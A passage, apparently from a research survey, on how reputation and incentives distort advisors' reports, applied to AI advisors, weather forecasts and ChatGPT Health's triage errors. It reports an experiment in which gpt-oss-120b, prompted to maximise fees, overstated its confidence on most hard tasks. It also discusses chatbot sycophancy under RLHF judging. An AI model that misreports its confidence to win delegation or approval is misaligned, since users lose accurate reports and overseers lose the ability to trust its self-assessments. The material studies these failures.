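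The main experiment had 94 participants. After some practice, reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue, and 37% of the time when 80% were. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest. The theory predicts that reporters might switch from mostly truthful to mostly untruthful between the two conditions, but only about 15% did. 41% mostly misreported in both, and 30% were mostly truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying.

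Evaluators had more trouble. When 80% of cores were blue, more of the "blue" reports were false, so whether a report was correct revealed less about the urn. Evaluators should have given it less weight, but they gave it more. When a "blue" report turned out wrong in that condition, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, although the reporters' actual behaviour justified about 44%. They seem to have treated accuracy as a sign of honesty.

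Meloso and colleagues also replaced the evaluators with computers that trusted every report and applied Bayes' rule. Truthful reporting rose by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, when 60% of cores were blue, but did not change when 80% were. Computers that started out unsure and learned from experience had no detectable effect in either condition. Trust therefore increased honesty only when an honest report was also the most likely to be right. Trusting an advisor more would not be enough to make it report honestly on a rare danger.

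### Choosing between an expert and a quack

In these models, the advisor's payoff is the user's belief about it. Often, though, the payoff depends on a choice the user makes based on that belief, such as which of two advisors to keep. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, show that this difference can restore honesty. Their main application is to raters who compare two chatbots' answers to the same question, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the raters' choices help determine which answers a model learns to give. One chatbot, which the paper calls the expert, has the source or tool needed to answer, and the other, the quack, can only produce something plausible. The rater wants to pick the expert, and each chatbot gains from being picked.

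Suppose the correct answer is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The expert knows it and the quack has no idea. The judge's estimate is never more than 20 off, so any answer further from it must be wrong. If only one of the two answers is within that range, the judge picks it, but if both are, the choice is harder.

If the judge then tossed a coin, the quack would stick to answers near the middle. An answer of 50 would be plausible 40% of the time and would win half of those contests. An answer of 100 would be plausible only 20% of the time, because the judge's rough idea is seldom that high. The quack would be choosing answers the judge already finds believable, which in a chatbot would be a form of sycophancy.

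The judge can remove that pull by favouring the more extreme answer when both are plausible. With the right degree of favour, a plausible answer of 100 from the quack wins 87% of the time, and a plausible answer of 50 wins 43% of the time. Both answers then give the quack about a 17% chance of winning overall. The quack can therefore spread its answers over the whole range in the same way as true answers. If it does, two plausible answers are equally likely to be the expert's, so the judge loses nothing by favouring the more extreme one.

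The expert could win more of the close contests by exaggerating, but an exaggerated answer might fail the plausibility check, which a truthful answer always passes. Hörner and Onuchic prove that telling the truth is the expert's best strategy. In this example, the judge picks the expert about 83% of the time, and no other rule or form of debate could do better.

The result depends on the judge choosing between the chatbots. If raters instead rewarded each chatbot in proportion to their belief that it was the informed one, two plausible answers would have to earn the same reward, and the quack would return to giving middling answers.

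It also requires that one speaker be better informed than the other and that both know which one is. The judge must know something about the subject, must choose one of the two, and must favour extreme answers to the right degree. The judge's own interest doesn't ensure that last condition, because at exactly that degree the judge is indifferent between the two answers. There are also worse equilibria, including one in which both speakers babble and the judge picks at random.

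The proof still holds if the expert is imperfectly informed, as long as the quack sees only a noisier version of the expert's evidence. But it no longer applies if the two have independent evidence about the answer, which may be the more common case when two different chatbots each have information the other lacks. The theory also fits poorly when both answers come from the same model, because neither speaker is the expert.

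A quack's errors also depend on its reputation. A quack that the judge initially thinks is 75% likely to be the expert keeps its answers between about 33 and 67, while a less trusted quack uses the whole range. The answers a well-regarded chatbot makes up should therefore be blander and harder to notice. When there is only one speaker, whom the judge can accept or reject, the quack may instead overuse extreme answers, because an extreme claim that passes the judge's check is more impressive.

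### Changing the advice

An advisor often reports on the same risk more than once as evidence comes in, and users can learn about the advisor as well as the risk from its revisions. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies experts who know their own ability and forecast the same event twice. When new evidence contradicts the first forecast, the more able experts follow the evidence, but the less able sometimes repeat their forecast because standing by it will look like good judgement if it turns out right.

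Hearing that a colleague agrees makes an expert more likely to stick to their first opinion. Lukyanov finds that decisions can be most accurate when the expert hears about some agreements but no disagreements until after revising that opinion. The expert can then take silence as a sign that the colleague may have disagreed, which encourages them to follow the new evidence. The gain is small, and in one example it was about three more correct decisions per thousand than with full disclosure. It can also become a loss when some errors are worse than others. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, telling the expert nothing can work better.

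Users may also distrust an advisor that never changes its mind. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, a Waseda University working paper (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), considers doubts about an advisor's knowledge together with doubts about its motives. A pot is either blue, with three blue balls and two red, or red, with three red balls and two blue. In each round the advisor draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and then tells a guesser that the pot is blue or that it is red. Some advisors want the guesser to be right. Others earn money whenever the guesser says "blue", and others whenever the guesser says "red".

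In the model, biased advisors never change their advice, so a revision shows that the advisor is honest. But it also shows that the evidence is nearly balanced. An advisor that switches from blue to red after 30 draws has seen at most three more red balls than blue, so a guesser who has privately drawn four more blue balls than red should ignore the new advice. Advice that never changes may come from a biased advisor or from an honest one whose evidence pointed steadily in one direction.

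A guesser with no private evidence should follow every piece of advice, however likely the advisor is to be biased, because the advice is still slightly informative and the guesser has nothing else to go on. A guesser who gets one private draw in each of ten rounds should sometimes ignore a change of advice, however likely the advisor is to be honest. If that guesser starts out less than 96.6% sure that the advisor is honest, they should sometimes ignore unchanging advice too.

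An online experiment with 262 participants found more distrust than the model predicts. Guessers who had no private evidence and faced a possibly biased human advisor followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow advice that had just changed, and less likely to follow it the longer it had stayed the same. When they knew the advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but changes still did. Having private evidence did not make guessers less accurate overall, and it seems to have helped them reject wrong advice.

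Participants followed computer advisors about 6 percentage points more often, though the estimate is imprecise. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that automated advice could therefore ease the dilemma, but their evidence is mixed. When a computer that might be biased changed its advice, people still became less willing to follow it, and the extra compliance was greatest, at about 15 points, when the computer actually was biased. These computers followed simple rules that participants knew in advance, including a 10% error rate. Users of a commercial AI model rarely know this much about how it reaches its advice.

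The human advisors changed their advice more than they should have. About 90% of unbiased advisors' recommendations matched the majority of the three latest draws, as if the earlier draws did not count. On average they switched 3.7 times in ten rounds, while the unbiased computers, which used all the evidence, switched 2.6 times. Guessers therefore had some reason to be wary of changes. They had no such reason to be wary of repeated advice, because the same answer round after round was good evidence that the answer was right, even from an advisor that looked only at its latest draws.

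## An advisor whose failures show only when it is followed

In most of the models so far, users find out what was correct whatever they decide. But often they find out only if they follow the advisor. A software engineer who writes a feature instead of giving it to an AI coding tool never learns whether the tool would have succeeded. The advisor's reports therefore affect how much evidence users see about the advisor. The mechanic's customers had a version of this problem, because a mechanic nobody hired did no repairs they could judge.

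### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues model this situation as the Confidence Game, in which the advice concerns the advisor's own chance of success. In each of two rounds, the advisor gets a task, privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays a fee and delegates the task or does it personally, which takes more effort but always succeeds. The advisor collects the fee even if it fails. The user sees how well the advisor did only after delegating.

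The user is unsure of both the advisor's honesty and its ability. Ability here means the share of tasks that are easy for the advisor, and a strategic advisor is one that reports whatever earns it the most fees over the two rounds. A single report can raise the user's opinion of the advisor's honesty while lowering their opinion of its ability, or the reverse. A report of low confidence, for example, may suggest that the advisor is honest but not very able.

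Suppose a finished feature is worth 10 points to the engineer, writing it personally takes 6 points of effort, and the fee for delegating it is 2 points. The advisor succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. An engineer who does the work gains 4 points, and one who delegates gains 10p – 2 on average, where p is the advisor's chance of success. Delegating is therefore better if p is above 0.6. In general, the threshold is 1 – (effort – fee)/reward. An engineer who could see which tasks were easy would delegate those and do the rest.

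In the last round, a strategic advisor has no future fees to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task. If h is the probability that the advisor is honest, high reports come from all the easy tasks and from a share 1 – h of the hard ones. Arghal and colleagues call the ratio of the two the trust index:

trust index = P(easy) / P(hard and advisor strategic) = 0.5 / (0.5 × (1 – h)) = 1/(1 – h).

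The engineer should act on a high report if the index is at least (0.6 – 0.2)/(0.9 – 0.6), or 1.33, which requires h to be at least 0.25. When h is exactly 0.25, the advisor would send 87.5 high reports per 100 tasks and succeed at 52.5 of them, which is 60%. If h is lower, the engineer should ignore the reports and do all the work.

An advisor's high ability can also make its reports useless. If 80% of tasks were easy, the advisor would succeed 76% of the time on average, and there would be an equilibrium in which the engineer delegated every task. That equilibrium would exist only if h were at most 75%, because the engineer does better to heed a low report when the advisor is probably honest.

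### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic advisor never consistently tells the truth in the first round, even to protect its next fee. Sobel's enemy, by contrast, does tell the truth in the first round when the first decision matters little. Suppose the engineer expected every advisor to be truthful. The engineer would then take a high report to mean that the task was easy, and would blame a failure on the bad luck that spoils 10% of easy tasks. An advisor with a hard task could report high confidence, collect the fee, fail, and lose no reputation. A truthful low report would forgo the fee and make the advisor look less able. The engineer would miss the lie because of this trust, which could not happen in Sobel's model.

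The proof for the first round leaves out equilibria in which both sides do worse in the last round than they could. If those equilibria were included, the user could keep first-round reports honest by refusing to delegate after a high report, even to an advisor worth trusting. But this would work only if the advisor did exactly as well with either report, so leaving out those equilibria does little to weaken the result.

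### When a reputation survives a failure

How much a strategic advisor bluffs depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the engineer knows that half the tasks are easy and doubts only the advisor's honesty. If strategic advisors always report high confidence, an honest advisor sends a high report and then fails on 5% of all tasks, and a strategic one on 45%. A failure therefore divides the odds of honesty by nine. A success also lowers them slightly, by a factor of 0.82, because strategic advisors send more high reports of every kind. The engineer must still be at least 25% sure of the advisor's honesty to act on its next high report, which gives these regions:

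| Engineer's belief that the advisor is honest | After a failure | After a success | When a strategic advisor bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 29% ("exposed") | trust lost | trust lost | if this fee matters more to it than the next |
| 29% to 75% ("fragile") | trust lost | trust kept | if this fee matters more than 0.8 times as much as the next |
| Above 75% ("robust") | trust kept | trust kept | always |

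The myopia threshold is 0.8. A bluff on a hard task fails 80% of the time, and in the fragile region the advisor loses its next fee with each failure. In the robust region the advisor loses nothing by bluffing, however much it values the future.

An advisor below the myopia threshold bluffs some of the time. If it never bluffed, the engineer would see every failure as innocent, and bluffing would carry no penalty. When the engineer is 50% sure that the advisor is honest, the advisor bluffs on a quarter of its hard tasks. One failure then lowers the engineer's belief to 25%, where the engineer is indifferent between trusting the advisor and not, and sometimes forgives it. If the advisor values this fee half as much as the next, the engineer forgives it 37.5% of the time. A more patient advisor would bluff just as often but be forgiven more. A more trusted advisor would bluff more often, on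 44% of hard tasks if the engineer's belief was 60% and on all of them if it was 75% or higher.

Doubt about an advisor's ability makes its reputation easier to lose. Suppose the advisor is equally likely to be a kind that finds 80% of tasks easy or a kind that finds 20% easy. A failure also suggests that the advisor is the less able kind, so the robust region begins at 87% instead of 75%.

These results come from a game with one round of consequences. Arghal and colleagues let the second round stand for the whole future, since the advisor's later income depends only on the reputation it carries forward. But over many rounds, users could compare the advisor's reports with several outcomes, and an advisor that had lost their trust might win some back. The user in the model also never thinks ahead. A user who did would sometimes delegate a task just to test the advisor, making it harder for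 the advisor to avoid scrutiny.

### Hiding a good chance of success

An advisor can also under-report by claiming low confidence on an easy task. It has little reason to do so if the user delegates only after high reports, because it would give up a fee that it would probably have earned without harming its reputation. An advisor gains from under-reporting only if users treat a low report at least as well as a high one. But honest advisors report high confidence on all their easy tasks, so strategic advisors can reverse the meaning of the reports only by outnumbering them. Under-reporting can therefore occur in equilibrium only if the user thinks the advisor is less than 50% likely to be honest.

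In one of the paper's numerical examples, the user is only 15% sure that the advisor is honest, but 86% of tasks are easy. A strategic advisor reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on 30% of the hard ones. The user never delegates after a high report, and delegates after five in six low ones. This odd result is a possible equilibrium, but it requires the user to treat low confidence as a better sign than high confidence, and the advisor to expect that. It is unlikely to arise with a product whose users take its words at face value.

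### A language model in the advisor's place

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (released in 2025), in the advisor's position. They told it whether its chance of success on the current task was 85% or 15%, so any gap between that figure and its report could not come from poor self-knowledge. In the prompt, they also told the model that it was a strategic, high-ability agent and should choose its report to maximise its fees over two rounds. They described the user's beliefs too, and created 100 situations by varying those beliefs and the weight on each fee. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down the fee it expected from each option, now and later.

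The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence on the easy tasks, reporting high confidence on 98% of them. It overstated its confidence on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations.

The bluffing rates follow the theory only in part:

| Share of hard tasks reported as high | First fee has 5% of the weight | 25% | 45% | 65% |
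|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reputation: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust reputation: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile reputation: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile reputation: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| User ignores reports: model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

In the theory, the myopia threshold is a weight of 46%, and the model bluffed more when the weight rose from 45% to 65%. But it also bluffed more for robust reputations, where the threshold should make no difference. The close match for fragile reputations is also partly a coincidence of averaging. The theoretical rate below the threshold ranges from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%.

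The model's own figures suggest that it bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated the fees it would receive. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the fee the model wrote down implied only a 68% chance of delegation. When its reputation was robust and the next fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half of that fee. Its choices were consistent with these mistaken beliefs. When its figures favoured one report over the other, it chose that report 95% of the time.

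The model's behavior depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Under four other versions that described the same game, it bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks, so 56% is the lowest of the five rates. When asked only for its report, the model responded to the weight on the first fee and hardly at all to the user's trust, but asking it to also predict what the user would do reversed this. Testing the model with one set of instructions therefore can't show that it has a fixed strategy it would follow elsewhere.

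The experiment shows that a model will misreport its confidence when its instructions give it a reason to, even though nothing tells it to lie. Whether training on fees or approval would produce the same behaviour wasn't tested. A model trained on real fees might bluff more, because it would learn how readily users delegate instead of underestimating it. No people took part, and the "user" was a formula that applied Bayes' rule.

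### The same model on real questions

In ordinary use, a model has to estimate its own chance of being right. Arghal and colleagues therefore gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a public benchmark, and asked each question both plainly and as a task in the game. This produced 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

When asked plainly, the model was 82% confident on average and right 73% of the time. In the game, it was 86% confident and right 67% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points, but most of the increase came from the drop in accuracy, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to bluffing. The paper tested several explanations for the drop, including prompt length, but did not find the cause.

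The loss of information is clearer evidence of a problem for users. When the model was asked plainly, its confidence was on average 29 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 14 points in the game. More than half of its reports in the game gave complete certainty. Answers it rated at 90% or above were right 87% of the time when it was asked plainly and 74% in the game, so a user who relied on those ratings would have been wrong twice as often in the game.

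The paper also found that on 65% of the questions where the model's plain confidence was below 60%, it reported 60% or more in the game. Some of this may be noise. The model's answers vary between attempts, so questions picked for their low first rating are likely to get a higher second one even without an incentive.

### What the misreporting costs

Arghal and colleagues measured how much users lose to the misreporting by comparing what they would gain from the language model with what they would gain from an honest advisor. The engineer's case illustrates the method. Over 100 tasks, an engineer working alone gains 400. With an honest advisor, the engineer gains 7 on each of the 50 easy tasks and 4 on each of the 50 hard ones, or 550 in all, so the advisor adds 150.

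Now suppose the advisor is strategic and bluffs on 56% of hard tasks, or 28 of the 50. An engineer who believes every report gains nothing on average from those 28, and the total falls to 438, a loss of about 75% of the advisor's value. Knowing about the bluffing wouldn't help, because 65% of the tasks with high reports still succeed, which is above the 60% threshold. The engineer can't tell which of these tasks are hard, so should still delegate them all.

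If the advisor bluffed on every hard task, the trusting engineer would delegate everything and gain only 350, less than by working alone. Tasks with high reports would succeed just 55% of the time, so an engineer who knew this would stop delegating and recover 50. The other 150 would still be lost, because the reports would no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

The paper makes the same calculation over two rounds, using the model's measured behaviour and all 25 combinations of user beliefs. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains that an honest advisor would bring. No user could recover 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the necessary information. A user who knows how strategic advisors report and how common they are could recover the other 29%. The unrecoverable share rises from 59% when 10% of advisors are honest to 95% when 90% are. Warning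 users to be sceptical would therefore help least when most advisors are honest.

The 68% depends heavily on assumptions about the second round, which the experiment did not measure. The paper assumes that strategic advisors bluff on every hard task in that round, where about two thirds of the loss falls. It also assumes that low-ability advisors behave like the high-ability model, but when the team told the model in 20 of the situations that it had low ability, it bluffed 11 points less often. On the other hand, the 68% comes from the prompt that led to the smallest loss, and the prompt that led to the largest gave 85%.

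More able advisors reduce the user's loss but don't eliminate it. If every advisor is strategic, a trusting user does better with no advisor unless at least 64% of advisors are the able kind, which find 80% of tasks easy. Even if all of them are able, the user loses 36% of the possible gains. Once more than 73% are able, a user who knows how strategic advisors report but underestimates their ability turns down so much good work that they do worse than a user who believes everything.

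The assumption that users apply Bayes' rule fits most people poorly, but it may fit software that assigns work by a formula. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers systems that choose which of several AI agents gets a task based on the confidence each agent states. An agent that overstates its confidence can displace a better-suited one. The paper proposes scoring agents by occasionally checking outcomes, and notes that exaggeration may still benefit an agent close to the cut-off.

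### Advising against action to avoid being judged

The advisor in the Confidence Game loses a fee whenever the user turns it down, so it has a strong reason to want to be tested. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, study an expert that cares only about looking accurate and has no such reason. If the expert advises an investor against a start-up and nobody funds it, the investor never learns whether it would have succeeded. Similarly, a referee who recommends rejecting an academic article can keep it obscure, so nobody questions the recommendation.

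Suppose a start-up has a 30% chance of success and the expert's private evidence is right 90% of the time. Favourable evidence raises the chance of success to 79%, so an expert who then recommends investing has a 79% chance of being proved right. If the expert advises against it, nobody invests, so investors who think the expert truthful stay 95% sure that the advice was right. An expert with favourable evidence therefore looks better by rejecting the start-up, even though it will probably succeed.

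In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, users always learn the outcome, and an expert with 90% accuracy can report truthfully if the initial chance of success is between 10% and 90%. When negative advice hides the outcome, that range shrinks to 50–90%. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because the expert can no longer credibly recommend anything that people already doubt, such as a film by a little-known director. An AI advisor that gains by looking accurate could have the same incentive to advise against whatever its users would otherwise try. Whether an AI that reports dangers would lean toward warnings or reassurance depends on which of them hides the outcome.

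A better reputation can make the problem worse. Suppose people will invest in a start-up if they think its chance of success is at least 25%, and they start at 40%. Negative advice from an expert who is right 65% of the time lowers their estimate to 26%, so they invest anyway and find out whether the expert was right. This expert does best by telling the truth. Negative advice from an expert who is right 90% of the time lowers the estimate to 7%, so nobody invests. The more accurate expert can therefore hide the outcome by advising against investing, and cannot be believed because they have a reason to do so. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect.

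A second expert can reverse both results. If two experts with 90% accuracy advise at the same time and disagree, the start-up's chance of success goes back to 40%, people invest, and the outcome becomes known. Neither expert can count on hiding it, and both can be truthful. But two experts with 65% accuracy can hide the outcome together, because two negative reports lower the chance to 16%. Each then has a reason to advise against the start-up, and their advice is no longer reliably truthful. A second AI advisor could therefore make either advisor more honest or less honest, depending on whether its advice makes users more or less likely to act.

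A good reputation can also expose an expert to more tests. In the model in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a client always follows a recommendation of the safe option, but follows a recommendation of the risky one more often if the expert is well regarded. In a second model by Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), the people who carry out the advice choose how hard to work at it depending on the expert's reputation, so the outcome partly reflects their effort. For instance, if engineers check an AI's code more carefully when they distrust the AI, it may build up a better record than its unaided work deserves.

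## Predicting whether the advisor will overstate or understate risk

Economic models of advice predict different distortions. Morris's well-meaning advisor holds back warnings to avoid looking biased, while the health agency in Mathevet and colleagues' model warns too often. An assessor can often predict which way a particular advisor will lean from even rough answers to four questions: which report users accept more readily, which errors they notice, how heavily they blame the advisor for each, and how much its future use counts.

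### Working out the advisor's threshold

Suppose an advisor can either warn users about an event or reassure them. Users should take precautions when the risk of the event exceeds 30%, so an honest advisor would warn above 30% and reassure below it. But users accept reassurance 90% of the time and warnings only 50% of the time, perhaps because precautions are a nuisance. The advisor gains one point for each warning or reassurance that a user accepts. If it reassures a user and the event then happens, it loses D future acceptances, but it loses none for a false alarm.

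An advisor that puts the risk at p can expect 0.5 points from a warning and 0.9 – pD from a reassurance. Warning therefore pays when

p > 0.4/D.

At D = 1, the advisor warns only when the risk is above 40%. It reassures users whose risk is between 30% and 40%, so it understates risk. At D = 4, it warns of any risk above 10%, including risks that users could sensibly accept, so it overstates risk. Its threshold matches the users' own threshold of 30% only when D is about 1.33. If D is below 0.4, the advisor won't warn even of a certain disaster.

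D depends on how much the user blames the advisor for a miss and how often they would consult it again. If a miss makes a user 10 percentage points less likely to accept each later report, the advisor loses an average of one acceptance over ten more consultations and four over forty. The same advisor could therefore gain by understating risk to occasional users and overstating it to regular ones. A model whose training scored each answer only on the user's immediate reaction would behave as if D were zero.

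False alarms usually cost something too. In general, the advisor gains by warning when the risk exceeds

(acceptance gap + cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm).

The acceptance gap is how much more often users accept reassurance than warnings. Each cost is the number of future acceptances the advisor loses when users notice that kind of error, multiplied by the chance that they notice it. Small changes in these quantities can reverse the direction:

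| Circumstances | Advisor warns above | Compared with the users' 30% |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1, false alarms cost nothing | 40% | understates risk |
| D = 4, false alarms cost nothing | 10% | overstates |
| D = 4, but users notice only one miss in four | 40% | understates |
| D = 4, each false alarm costs 1 | 28% | overstates slightly |
| As above, but heeded warnings hide false alarms | 20% | overstates |
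| As above, but users treat every uneventful warning as a false alarm | 31% | understates slightly |

If users accepted both reports equally often, the advisor would be honest when users blamed it 7/3 times as heavily for a miss as for a false alarm. A 30% threshold is right only if a miss is 7/3 times as bad as a needless precaution.

Acceptance rates may change as users learn how the advisor behaves. When D is 1 and false alarms carry no penalty, the advisor warns only if the risk is at least 40%, so users have good reason to heed its warnings. If they start accepting 60% of warnings, the gap narrows to 0.3 and the advisor's threshold falls to 30%. When D is 4, learning can't fully correct the advisor, because its threshold would rise only to 25% even if users accepted every reassurance and ignored every warning.

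The harm depends on how many cases lie between the two thresholds. In the imaginary clinic, every patient had a risk of either 5% or 40%. An advisor that warned above 10% would have given the same reports there as an honest one. A test that uses only clear-cut cases can therefore miss a badly placed threshold.

The formula also leaves out the advisor's incentive to give the answer users already expect. This incentive matters most when the advisor gains by looking accurate.

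### When heeding a warning hides the evidence

The last two rows of the table cover cases where heeding a warning can prevent the event. Users who trust the advisor and heed its warning can't tell a false alarm from a successful precaution. If precautions always work, only the half of users who ignore warnings can recognise a false alarm, which halves the advisor's average penalty for one. The threshold falls from 28% to (0.4 + 0.5)/(4 + 0.5), or 20%, so the advisor can exaggerate more.

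Users may instead conclude that a warning was a false alarm whenever no harm follows, even if their precautions prevented it. The advisor then loses a point for every heeded warning, whatever the true risk was, and its threshold for warning rises to 31%. An assessor therefore needs to know both whether users see an uneventful outcome and how they interpret it.

These two figures don't account for the one user in ten who rejects a reassurance and takes precautions anyway. Those precautions hide some of the advisor's misses, and including these users raises the thresholds by two or three points.

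### Rain forecasts

Weather forecasting offers a fairly clean test of the prediction. People check forecasts daily and soon learn whether it rained, even when they heeded the forecast, because carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. They will probably blame the forecaster more if they get soaked after a reassuring forecast than if they carry an umbrella for nothing. A commercial forecaster with an audience to keep would then resemble the advisor with D = 4, and should overstate small chances of rain.

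Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States with the rain that fell. Same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain on average, predicting 23.2% when it rained 18.0% of the time. The gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 points in the other months. When the same-day forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time, but near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

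But the company's software may have produced the bias. Forecasters set the probabilities indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest change to the underlying figures that fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry. Bickel and Kim suggest that the program treated these probabilities as nearly equivalent, in which case the forecasters could have overstated small chances of rain without meaning to.

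A much larger study followed. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from The Weather Channel, the public National Weather Service and CustomWeather, another commercial provider. The table gives the average forecast minus the observed frequency of rain, in percentage points:

| Provider | Next day, October–March | Next day, April–September | Three days ahead, October–March | Three days ahead, April–September |
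|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel | +3.2 | +0.6 | –2.0 | –2.6 |
| National Weather Service | –1.7 | –3.0 | –5.0 | –6.0 |
| CustomWeather | –3.0 | –6.4 | –0.8 | –1.7 |

These results don't support a general rule that commercial forecasters exaggerate rain. CustomWeather also has customers to keep, yet it understated the chance of rain at every range from one to fourteen days. The Weather Channel's bias in next-day forecasts for the warmer months fell from 6.4 points in the earlier study to close to zero in the later one. But the later study left out same-day forecasts, so it doesn't show whether a same-day forecast of 20% was still as misleading.

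The National Weather Service's figures are also hard to interpret. The Service does not display a 0% chance of rain and seldom displays 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as 0%. They thought most users would do the same. This choice lowers the Service's average forecast and may partly explain why it appears to understate the chance of rain.

The Weather Channel deliberately avoids forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believes users would take this to mean it doesn't know. Rain fell in only about 22% of the forecast periods, so a 50% forecast would have told users that rain was much more likely than usual. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the policy makes the forecasts worse. This is a clear case of an advisor giving up accuracy to look knowledgeable, but the evidence for the motive is the company's own explanation, since a fault in its software could equally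 have caused the shortage of 50% forecasts.

### ChatGPT Health's errors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. The team varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading opinion such as a friend's reassurance. This gave 16 prompts for each of the 60 versions, or 960 responses in all.

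Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. They gave half the vignettes a single correct answer, and ChatGPT Health did much better on the intermediate ones than at the extremes:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
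| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

It under-triaged 52% of its responses to emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. In all 33 of these responses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of its responses for patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment. It sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

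The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 responses. Its failures were therefore in cases where the danger was less obvious. A badly placed threshold would cause errors in such cases, but so would poor medical judgement.

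### Why the pattern does not reveal its cause

Incentives, poor ability and the design of a test can all produce the same pattern of errors, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the cause. Any of the three could explain ChatGPT Health's errors.

Incentives could produce errors in both directions if users accept some kinds of advice more often than others. Suppose they accept advice to stay at home 90% of the time and advice to book a routine appointment 85% of the time. With D = 1 and no penalty for false alarms, an advisor would suggest an appointment whenever the risk of staying at home exceeded 5%. If users accepted an appointment within two days 90% of the time but a trip to the emergency department only 50% of the time, the same advisor would send them there only when the risk of waiting exceeded 40%. It would over-triage mild cases and under-triage severe ones. This is a possible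 explanation, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not measure what the model gained from either kind of advice.

An honest advisor with limited ability could make the same errors. Suppose it thinks a case is 45% likely to be an emergency, 30% likely to need a doctor within two days, and 25% likely to need one within weeks. If it tries to be as few levels off as possible on average, it will choose "within two days", which is off by an average of 0.70 levels, compared with 0.80 for "emergency". This would be poor advice if delay could kill the patient, but the advisor needn't be trying to please anyone.

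Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health leans towards the middle of the four-level triage scale because its training data contained too few extreme cases. A reviewer in the paper's *Peer Review File* also thought that the training data probably explained the pattern. The scale contributes too, because errors at the lowest level can only be over-triage and errors at the highest can only be under-triage.

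Missing information probably explains much of the over-triage. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the mild cases when it had only symptoms and history, and 34% when it also had findings such as test results. For a patient with a sore throat, it usually recommended an appointment unless a test had already ruled out a bacterial infection, as an honest advisor might. The extra findings did not help in emergencies, where under-triage was 56% with them and 47% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

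The model's explanations also don't show whether it understated what it knew or recognized the warning signs but misjudged their importance. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, notes that the tool often named a dangerous finding and then reassured the patient anyway. In the asthma case, it described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of trouble, but added that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

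Stated confidence is also a poor predictor of whether an advisor will misstate risk. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated the urgency too low in 23 responses to emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in almost 96% of all their ratings, so their confidence hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

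### How much the test format matters

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect typical health conversations in ChatGPT and was misleading about its real-world performance. A spokesperson also told Gizmodo that in practice, follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the assessment of risk. The study required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters immediately, even if it would normally have asked for more information.

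Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated this objection. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave its 60 basic vignettes to six other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency vignettes, the models' under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

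| Format | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a letter as the answer | 17% |
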